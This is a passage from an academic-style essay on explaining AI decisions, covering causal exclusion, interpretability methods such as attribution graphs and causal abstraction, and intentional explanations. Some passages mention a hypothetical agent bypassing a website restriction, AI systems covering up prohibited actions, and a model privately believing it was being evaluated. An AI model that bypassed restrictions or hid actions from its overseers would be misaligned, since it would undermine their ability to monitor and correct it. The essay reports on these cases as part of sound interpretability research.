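The defender of the full trace can adapt an argument about minds by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose the monkey's intention causes it to reach. The reach is a physical event, so some physical state was sufficient for it, and that state is plausibly the one that realises the intention. According to the exclusion principle, if a state is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that supervenes on it can also cause that effect. So the intention did not cause the reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes this argument as the leading objection to the view that mental causes are distinct from physical ones. Applied to the network, the argument would mean that the exact numbers caused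 the refusal and "at least one late payment" did not.

List and Menzies reply that being sufficient for an effect is different from causing it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill will not get pregnant, but the pill makes no difference, because he would not have got pregnant without it. Kim answers that causation means production, which requires more than the effect depending on the cause. List and Menzies object that Kim never explains what production is.

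They also prove that, if causes are difference-makers, the exclusion principle holds in some systems and fails in others. Sometimes only the lower level makes a difference. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson, the crimson, not the redness, would have made the difference. Both levels make a difference in some cases where a slight change in the lower-level details would have removed the effect. The case of the applicant's colleague, who scored exactly 50 under the formula, is similar. If the network gave her 50.001, a tiny change to many of its weights would have led to a refusal, so her loan depended on the exact weights as well as on her low debts.

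Jäger's repaired theory preserves the exclusion principle, but this does not help Kim, because the theory still allows some effects to have higher-level causes. In those cases, the lower-level state is not a cause.

A defender of the full trace has another reason not to rely on Kim's argument. The numbers in the trace supervene on electrical charges in the bank's computer, and those charges were sufficient for the refusal. If lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, the charges exclude the arithmetic as well as the late payments, and the real explanation would be a record of the charges. So the argument cannot show that the computation is the right level for explaining an output.

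### Accuracy and intentional explanation

Low-level description has one clear advantage, which is accuracy. Zerilli, following Dennett, grants that the most accurate way to predict what a chess computer will do would be to calculate the flow of electrons through it, although this would take enormous effort. Predicting a trained network's output can be much easier, because anyone with a copy can run it.

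Someone may run a copy of a model and still not understand why it behaves as it does. Zerilli makes this point about agents in general, arguing that one could simulate an agent's behaviour and predict it with high confidence without understanding it. Páez treats the ability to say what would happen as a mark of understanding, but it is the person, not the computer, who must have that ability.

Accuracy matters most for outputs close to a threshold. If the formula matches the network's scores to within one point, the bank can safely use it to explain why it refused an applicant with a score of 36, but not to explain a decision about someone with a score of 50. For that decision, it should run the network itself.

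Even where a higher-level explanation is better, it need not cite beliefs or goals. "At least 150 mg" is more general than "exactly 150 mg", but it is still only a fact about a dose. Similarly, "at least one late payment" is a fact about the applicant. If the software agent bypassed restrictions whenever its instructions mentioned a deadline and never otherwise, the deadline would make the difference, but a deadline in the instructions is not a goal of the model. The case for intentional explanation depends on separate arguments for regarding some AI systems as agents, such as List's.

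### What each objection defeats

A full trace is enough to determine the output, and this is compatible with both objections. The objection about access shows that a trace is not enough for a person who wants to understand the output or do something about it. The objection about detail shows that citing the trace does not in itself identify what the output depended on. It does not show that any cause is missing, because one can work out the dependence from the weights. A bank that gives an applicant the full trace has concealed nothing, but it has left her to work out what the output depended on.

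### Models that people can read

A bank could avoid most of that work by using a model that people can read. Rudin proposed this in 2019 for high-stakes decisions, such as in medicine and criminal justice, arguing that developers should stop trying to explain black boxes after the fact. She argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as age or income. Zerilli cites a 2018 study in which Dressel and Farid found that two variables, an offender's age and number of previous convictions, could replace the 137 used by an American criminal risk assessment tool.

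Rudin's proposal meets both objections in the credit case. The applicant can follow the whole calculation and see from the formula that one late payment would have been enough for a refusal. Zerilli is more willing to accept explanations that are understandable without being complete or faithful, as long as they track the system's behaviour. A bank with a readable model does not have to make that compromise.

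The proposal remains a recommendation and an active area of research, and Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus devoted a 2026 paper to it. EU law has not made it a general rule, since the Court of Justice requires companies to explain complex processing but has not forbidden it. Lenders are well placed to adopt the proposal because they often work with a fairly short list of meaningful figures. It is of little use for the software agent, because nobody knows how to build a model that people can read like a formula and that can also browse websites and run commands. The agent's developers have to extract explanations from a network that training did not make readable.

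## What explanations recovered from inside a network provide

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to extract such explanations by identifying the internal parts of a trained network and what each part does. They already have the full numerical trace of the network's computation, but they want the algorithm behind it, stated in variables that mean something to people.

One line of the trace for the bank's network might record that a neuron output 13.2 and that the next layer multiplied this by −0.61. An algorithm stated in meaningful variables might be "count the late payments, multiply by eight and subtract the result". Both could be true of the same network, but the algorithm would be far more useful to Lucie, or to an engineer who had to change the network.

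### How researchers look for an algorithm

Many neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they respond to several things that appear unrelated. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation, called superposition. On this account, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. The paper therefore studies **features** rather than neurons. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme.

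To find features, researchers train a second network to imitate the parts of the language model that process information at each word. Training penalises the second network for copying their activity inaccurately and for using many features at once. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

Next, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by a connecting weight, so a feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the next feature's input. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about a fifth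 of the behaviour the graph explained.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers check it by applying Woodward's test for causes inside the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features partway through a run and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### How a model completed a sentence about Dallas

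*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In the paper's introductory example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it gave a probability of 98%. It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

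The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features made "Austin" more likely, both directly and through features that promote that word. The Dallas features were also connected to "Austin" without going through Texas.

The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model switched to other state capitals, giving Albany and Sacramento a probability of about a third each. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

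In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%. With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta" (78%), and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople" (93%).

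This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would have had no Texas step to replace. It is weaker evidence about how much that step contributed in the ordinary run. The researchers set the Texas features to minus two times their original activity and the California features to double strength, and they needed a factor of eight for places that were not US states. These strong interventions show that the Texas step can control the answer, but the memorised link may also have contributed when nobody interfered.

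The trace supports predictions that a list of influential words would not. "Dallas" and "capital" would probably both rank high on such a list, but the list would not show that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. If the model had wrongly answered "Houston", a trace might also show whether it had the wrong capital for Texas or had failed to use the word "capital". Both mistakes would produce the same answer, but an engineer would need to correct them differently.

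### How often the method works and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, which they call a biased sample. Even in these examples, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The researchers also simplified the Dallas graph by hand. Their "Texas" group combines features that each respond to something more specific, such as law and government in Texas. They decided these differences did not matter for this sentence. They chose the groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, which makes it less likely that they fitted the groups to the results.

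The replacement is another source of error. In a test by Ameisen and colleagues on a smaller language model, their largest replacement chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. They also warn that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, as the two programs for x² − y² illustrate.

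The original method also took the model's attention patterns as given. Attention is the operation that moves information from one word's position to another's. A graph could show that information from "Dallas" reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it from there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this a few months later.

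Some researchers doubt that a replacement is necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that people can understand most neurons directly. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles". About 90% of the poles examined had one main job, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If it is right, researchers could avoid the errors that a replacement introduces, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an output.

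### Causal abstraction

In the Dallas experiments, the researchers used their own judgment to decide whether the effects fitted the graph. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, applies a more exact standard to neural networks, taken from the theory of causal abstraction. On this theory, an algorithm explains a network if one can pair each of the algorithm's variables with a part of the network so that changing the variable leads to the same output as making the corresponding change in the network.

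Suppose researchers think that a network computes x² − y² as (x − y)(x + y), and that a certain group of neurons holds x − y. They run the network on (5, 3), where x − y is 2, x + y is 8 and the output is 16. They also run it on (7, 3), where x − y is 4. Then they run it on (5, 3) again, but replace the activity of those neurons with their activity from the (7, 3) run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will multiply 4 by 8 and return 32. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention.

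Other hypotheses about the same neurons predict other results. The table also includes a transfer from a run on (9, 4).

| What the neurons hold | Output for (5, 3) with the value from (7, 3) | Output for (5, 3) with the value from (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| x − y | 4 × 8 = 32 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| x + y | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 13 = 26 |
| x², in a network that squares first | 49 − 9 = 40 | 81 − 9 = 72 |
| A copy of x that the network uses only to compute x − y | (7 − 3) × 8 = 32 | (9 − 3) × 8 = 48 |

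An output of 32 therefore rules out x + y and x², but it does not establish that the neurons hold x − y. Because y is 3 in both runs, the output would be the same if the neurons held x and the network subtracted y later. The transfer from (9, 4) distinguishes the two possibilities. For this reason, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted output.

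The bank could test its network in the same way. If some neurons count late payments, the staff could copy those neurons' activity from a run with no late payments and insert it into our applicant's run. Her score should then rise from about 36 to about 52. If no group of neurons has this effect, the credit formula probably does not describe how the network computes her score.

### Mappings that do too much of the work

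Researchers can rarely expect to find x − y in a distinct group of neurons, so they usually need a mapping, a rule that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Passing the test is then no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

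The network that squares first shows how this can happen. For (5, 3), it holds 25 and 9 and never computes x − y. But a mapping can take square roots to recover 5 and 3, then translate these into a difference of 2 and a sum of 8. If we replace the difference with 4, taken from (7, 3), and keep the sum at 8, the corresponding numbers are 6 and 2, so the mapping puts 36 and 4 back into the network. The network subtracts them and returns 32, as the wrong algorithm predicts. It passes because the mapping carries out the steps that the network skips.

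The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves the differences between inputs and that changing a layer's activity can produce any of the possible outputs. The squaring network meets the first condition for positive numbers, because 5 and 3 can be recovered from 25 and 9, but a network that had discarded this information would not. Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice, using language models with random weights. These models could not work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, yet the researchers found mappings for this task that gave the predicted result in every test.

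Allowing only linear mappings, which most researchers use anyway, would make the squaring network fail, as it should, because no weighted sum of x² and y² equals x − y. A network that did use x − y but stored it nonlinearly would also fail, so this restriction relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information.

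*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the question to generalisation and prediction. If a mapping fitted to particular examples fails on new ones, that counts against it. This check is useful, but it would not rule out the square-root mapping, which works for every pair of numbers. The problem with that mapping is how much it computes, and there is no agreed limit on how much a mapping may compute. The Dallas experiments are less vulnerable to this objection because the researchers only turned features up or down.

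### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Even with simple mappings, more than one explanation can pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour without the rest, and used networks small enough that they could check every candidate.

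Researchers found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could fit several places in the network.

These were toy networks, and it is unclear how far the result extends to large ones. A richer task gives researchers more ways to tell hypotheses apart, but a larger network also allows many more hypotheses. Some of the circuits may not be competing explanations. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they examined, including the two routes from Dallas to Austin. If a network has two routes, an account of only one is true but incomplete.

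Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. This is reasonable for some purposes, such as the loan applicant's, if two circuits both lead to her refusal and respond in the same way to her late payments. But an engineer who wants to stop the network from penalising late phone bills needs to know about both circuits, because disabling one may leave the other in place. And if someone asks which procedure the network actually used, two incompatible algorithms can't both be the answer.

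### Philosophical defences

Several philosophers defend mechanistic interpretability as a way of explaining AI. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook object that most explainable AI research follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which uses a different method for each audience and situation. They accept that these methods can explain particular outputs, but argue that safety requires knowing how a system will behave with new inputs, which no collection of individual explanations provides. They propose studying networks as biologists study organisms, because training gives parts of a network roles that nobody planned.

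One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. Once someone had noticed the mistake, more experiments with labels would have shown how to repeat it. But the neurons explain why labels have this effect, and developers who found them could have anticipated the mistake before anyone tried a label.

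Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the strategy in terms taken from the new mechanists. Researchers decompose a task into smaller functions, localise each function in some part of the system, and may then recompose the parts into a model of the whole. In the Dallas case, the functions were finding the state and naming its capital, the parts were groups of features, and the simplified graph recombined them. Rabiza adds that mechanistic explanations stop at a level that suits the practical purpose. This helps answer the complaint that a full trace contains too much, because a researcher who has found the Texas features does not have to list the multiplications that compute them.

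Buijsman would object that a mathematical function has no working parts. Rabiza assumes that neurons are abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, which would make what they do physical. The experiments seem to support Rabiza. When researchers changed the values in a running model, its answer changed, which is hard to describe without treating those values as causes.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces, which must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. This definition excludes a surrogate model that only imitates a network's scores.

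Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field can succeed only if people can understand the explanations that networks contain. They call the conjecture that people can understand them the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It would be false of a network that has only a Type 2 theory, in Marr's sense, and so no simple description. The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers have recovered clear algorithms for some outputs, but Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was the enormous complexity behind even simple responses.

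### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

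One reason Lindsey gives is that reading what models write is becoming a less dependable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances led to its decision. Both questions concern a particular output, and investigators need answers before a complete theory of the model is available.

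The team has made more progress translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one tool for this, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

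This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so a description might mix accurate information with invented details that barely worsen the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model, in their words, "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Whether such internal states are really beliefs is a separate question.

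Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from a version that more reliably finds the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. A researcher might use the lens to look for Texas in the Dallas example without building an attribution graph.

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools also explain less than an algorithm would. Suppose one described the software agent's activity just before it bypassed the website's restriction, and the description mentioned a deadline. The description could be accurate even if the deadline had no effect on what the agent did. To find out whether it had an effect, researchers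 would have to remove the information about the deadline from the model's activity and see whether the agent still bypassed the restriction.

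## The case for explaining outputs by beliefs and goals

Suppose the researchers remove the information about the deadline and the agent stops bypassing the restriction. Many people would conclude that the agent had bypassed it because it wanted to finish on time and believed that asking for an access token would take too long. This is an intentional explanation, which explains behavior by beliefs, desires, goals or intentions rather than by features or weights. People usually explain each other's actions this way.

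Zerilli and List both build on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett to defend intentional explanations of AI systems. Zerilli argues that these explanations are often good enough for judging a machine's decision, while List argues that their success is evidence that the machine is an agent.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do.

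From the **physical stance**, we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For a computer, this means calculating the flow of electrons, which is accurate but very laborious. According to *Intentional Systems*, people mostly use this stance when something has broken down, for example to predict that a computer will not respond because it isn't plugged in.

From the **design stance**, we rely on what we know about how the computer should work and assume that it does. Someone who has the program can calculate the computer's reply to any move without knowing anything about the circuits.

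From the **intentional stance**, we treat a chess computer as a rational agent. We assume that it knows the rules and the position of the pieces and wants to win, and we ask what it should do given those beliefs and that desire. If a pawn attacks its queen and the queen can move to safety, we predict that it will probably move the queen. We don't need to see the program to predict this, and we would make the same prediction about almost any competent chess program.

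Such predictions are less exact than a calculation but still useful. In Zerilli's version of the example, a player can rank the 20 or 30 available moves from best to worst and expect the computer to choose one of the top four or so. With 30 moves available, four picked at random would include the computer's choice only about 13% of the time. The same beliefs and desires also explain a move after the computer has made it. If it moved a knight because that move ranked highest, anyone who plays chess well can judge whether the ranking was sound.

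Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts usefully and in great quantity. On this definition, whether a chess computer has beliefs depends only on whether treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour in this way. The stance is not worth the trouble for something as simple as an alarm clock.

### Whether people explain machines by their goals

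People readily take this stance towards machines. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road. The researchers told half the participants that the blue car drove itself, and called it only a car for the others. Each participant watched seven of 14 scenarios. For each one, they described what the car did, explained why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal and how the situation influenced it, and suggested changes that would have made it act differently.

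Even when participants only had to describe the car's actions, 38% of their answers contained phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "in order to". But the most common phrase was "wait to", which is weak evidence that anyone attributed a goal to the car.

Another 382 people then rated the 986 answers to the other three questions. They rated answers about the car's goal or the influences on the car slightly higher than answers about changes to the scenario, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10. Asking about goals produced no better explanations than asking about influences. But whichever question a writer had answered, the best predictor of a high rating was how much raters thought the answer addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions.

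Whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or just a car made no detectable difference to the ratings. The data favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1, both for the quality of the explanations and for how much raters thought they addressed goals. However, the questions about quality always referred to a self-driving car, so the result shows that people write about the goals of both kinds of car, but not that raters would accept goals equally readily for both.

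Participants in an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne preferred counterfactuals. They saw a program's decisions about whether someone had drunk too much to drive, and were more satisfied when told that the person would have been under the limit after 3 units of alcohol than when told that drinking 5 units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people like counterfactuals for simple systems but want to hear about goals once a system seems like an agent. This may be right, but their own comparison was not quite fair to counterfactuals, because they had asked for changes that would make the car act differently. A list of such changes may not explain why it acted as it did.

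The more serious limitation is that the raters judged only how good the explanations seemed. The letter that blamed late payments for a refusal caused by a postcode would probably have earned high ratings too. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that cite goals help people predict what a car will do. They also warn that a company could use goal vocabulary to avoid blame. After an accident, a statement about what the car "wanted" might draw attention away from the people who designed it.

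### Zerilli's argument

Zerilli offers a reason for using intentional explanations that does not depend on their popularity. The argument concerns one purpose, judging whether an automated decision was justified, and runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine makes a decision in place of a person, its explanation should by default meet the same standard as that person's would.
2. Intentional explanations are normally enough for judging whether a person's decision was justified.
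3. Intentional explanations are brief, so the people affected can understand them.
4. They support predictions, so people can check whether the factors they cite were really at work.
5. It is useful to treat machine-learning systems as having beliefs and goals.
6. So an intentional explanation that tracks a system's behaviour is often enough for judging whether its decision was justified.

Premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion by comparison with how we treat people, while premises 3 and 4 are meant to support it without that comparison. Both lines of argument depend on premise 5.

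Zerilli illustrates the brevity of explanations by beliefs and goals with a council that bans tall buildings. The council could say that it wants to protect local recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to do so. This would explain the decision much better than scans of its members' brains at crucial moments before the vote, and a resident could dispute the belief or object to the priority.

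Prediction matters because it lets people verify an explanation. If a loan officer says that she refused someone because of late payments, we can check whether she refuses similar applicants who have late payments and accepts those who don't. Zerilli asks only that explanations of machines predict at least as well as the reasons people give for their own decisions.

The conclusion is only that a good intentional explanation lets someone who knows about lending judge a refusal, not that it shows the refusal was right. Zerilli also accepts that other explanations could serve the same purpose if they are equally brief and predictive. For example, "The bank refused you because you had at least one late payment" is brief and supports predictions, but it attributes no beliefs to the network. Premises 3 and 4 therefore support short, predictive explanations in general. One has to look at cases to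 decide whether beliefs and goals add anything.

### The parole network

Zerilli's main example is a neural network that classifies offenders by their risk of reoffending. It takes 80 inputs, such as age and number of previous arrests, and has three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. Zerilli treats the inputs as the network's beliefs about a particular prisoner, and what it learned in training as its general beliefs. These might include the following, on a scale of seriousness from 1 to 10:

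- If the offence is above category 8 and the offender is over 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the offender has more than a certain number of past episodes, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the offender has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

For a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence was in category 7, all three beliefs point to a low risk, so we can predict the network's output without knowing any of its weights. But for a well-behaved 40-year-old whose first offence was in category 9, the belief about seriousness points to a high risk and the other two to a low one. To predict that output, we would have to know how much each belief counts, and adding that information would give us something very like the credit formula.

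Zerilli acknowledges the example is simplistic, but it shows how knowing such beliefs could help someone judge a decision. Suppose the network associated crime with being Hispanic and with having a sibling who had been convicted for picketing. A prisoner who learned this could challenge the score without knowing which neurons were involved.

But the prisoner would need to know whether the network used those factors. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, and an explanation that cites race instead. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. That seems too generous when the aim is to judge a decision. A decision based on race is open to different objections from one based on age, and a prisoner who raised the wrong objection might lose the case.

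Goals explain less than beliefs in this example. The network's goal is to assign risk scores, which Zerilli concedes is rather trivial. A human parole officer's goals would matter more, because an officer with a secret connection to a prisoner might believe the prisoner is dangerous and release him anyway. If we can always assume that the network acts on its beliefs about risk, its goal is the same for every prisoner and cannot explain why one got a higher score than another.

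In the credit case, the more informative goal may be the bank's. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that applicants who are refused credit could reasonably expect the explanation to mention the bank's financial aims. Such an explanation would cite a goal without attributing it to the model.

### The classifier that took snow for a sign of wolves

Zerilli describes a deep learning model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and finds in it a very pure example of intentional explanation. One could express the model's reasoning as "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf", plus the observation that this image contains snow. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone who hears this explanation can see that the classification was unjustified.

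The original experiment was more artificial than this suggests. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted model, on only 20 images. They chose the images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The features came from Google's Inception, a deep network trained beforehand, but the regression learned to rely on snow from those 20 images. The researchers wanted the classifier to be bad so they could test whether people would notice what was wrong with it.

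Researchers showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, ten classifications from a model that labeled images as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct, but the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had influenced the model, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

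This is good evidence that a brief explanation can help people judge a model, although some students may have noticed the snow because they looked at the same images twice. It is weaker evidence for citing beliefs, because the explanations were highlighted images with no mention of beliefs. The students worked out for themselves what the highlighted areas had in common.

It is also unclear which belief to attribute to the classifier. According to *Why Should I Trust You?*, it labelled an image "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Someone who thinks it believes that snow indicates a wolf would expect it to recognise a husky on a pale beach, but it would probably call the husky a wolf.

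### When intentional explanations are not enough

Zerilli allows several exceptions. The most obvious is when an explanation does not reliably predict the system's behaviour. Engineers also need to know about a system's design to repair a malfunction or improve its performance.

Simple systems are another exception. Zerilli suggests that the less a system's workings resemble a real decision, the more fully we should expect someone to explain them, at least when the stakes are high. A bank that uses the credit formula, for example, doesn't need to talk about what the formula "believes", because it can show the applicant the calculation.

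The remaining exception concerns correlations that nobody understands. One medical system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew this would not conclude that asthma protects people. But when nobody can find such a reason, we may know exactly which correlation a system relied on and still be unable to judge its decision. Zerilli discusses this as a case for deeper explanations of the system, but admits that even a fairly rich one may not help. We lack knowledge about the world, and examining the system may not supply it.

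### Whether machines should meet the same standard as people

Premise 1 comes from an earlier paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), in which Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worried that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes within seconds and later give a respectable reason without realising it was not the real one. We accept such reasons from people without asking to inspect their brains. *The Psychologist* reports a similar argument from researchers who say we "delude ourselves to understand" human decision-makers and conclude that demanding more of a more accurate algorithm could be bad for society.

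There is also a legal argument for keeping the human standard of explanation. An article on Verfassungsblog points out that under this standard, an administrative agency remains fully responsible for its decision, however it was produced, and people can question the agency about it in ordinary language. This is a good reason to require normal explanations from agencies, but it does not support attributing beliefs or aims to the model, because those in the explanations would be the agency's own.

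The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reject holding humans and algorithms to the same standard of transparency. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the aircraft's automatic stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system believed that the nose was too high and acted to correct it. This explanation may be true, but it omits what the manufacturer most needed to know, which is that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

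Zerilli's exception for malfunctions covers this case. We treat people similarly, since we would explain involuntary swearing by a neurological disorder and not by a desire to insult anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept this but argue that we can often inspect an algorithm's design when we could not inspect a brain. We can also change the design, which makes us more responsible for what the algorithm does. They conclude that algorithms should by default meet a higher standard, although other considerations can outweigh it.

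This seems right, especially since Zerilli, Knott and colleagues themselves agree that important decisions should be as transparent as feasible at a reasonable cost. If a bank can cheaply find out that its network relies on postcodes, it cannot excuse itself by saying that its loan officers don't fully understand their own decisions either. Intentional explanations can still be useful under a higher standard, but they may not be enough even when we would accept them from a person.

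Günther and Kasirzadeh also object to premise 5. They imagine an image classifier that detects dogs using a quantity such as x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity, so we cannot say what the classifier believes about dogs. An approximate belief might still predict many of its outputs, which could satisfy Zerilli, but it might not match what the classifier computes.

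How often this problem arises is partly an empirical question, and researchers have since found many features inside networks that do correspond to recognisable things. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff objects more generally that XAI methods do not reveal a model's reasons at all.

### How people live up to the reasons they give

The philosopher Uwe Peters raised a different objection to equal standards in 2022. Peters accepts that people often give the wrong reasons for their decisions, but argues that they then tend to act on those reasons in later decisions.

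The evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, which other philosophers had used to show that people are as opaque as machines. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. But when they later chose between the same two faces again, those who had been tricked tended to pick the one they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues found that people who had unknowingly defended the opposite of their original view on a policy often still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

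Peters explains this by arguing that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a recruiter rejects one candidate for lack of experience and then hires another with even less, colleagues will accuse the recruiter of inconsistency. People know this, so they try to act on the reasons they have given. By contrast, a program that produces post hoc explanations of a network has no effect on the network. If it attributes a prisoner's score to age when the network used ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until somebody corrects it.

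Peters therefore sees a danger in designing machines to give reasons as people do. We trust a doctor's reasons partly because we expect the doctor to stick to them. We may trust a machine in the same way without noticing that nothing makes it stick to the reasons it gives.

This objection weakens Zerilli's claim that we have no basis for thinking a machine's "reasons" are a less faithful guide to its behaviour than human reasons are to ours. It does not show that human reasons are more accurate overall, and Peters knows of no study that has compared the two. A later commitment also does not help someone who wants to know about a past decision. If a loan officer rejected an applicant because of her clothes but blamed her late payments, the explanation is false, even if the officer treats late payments strictly from then on.

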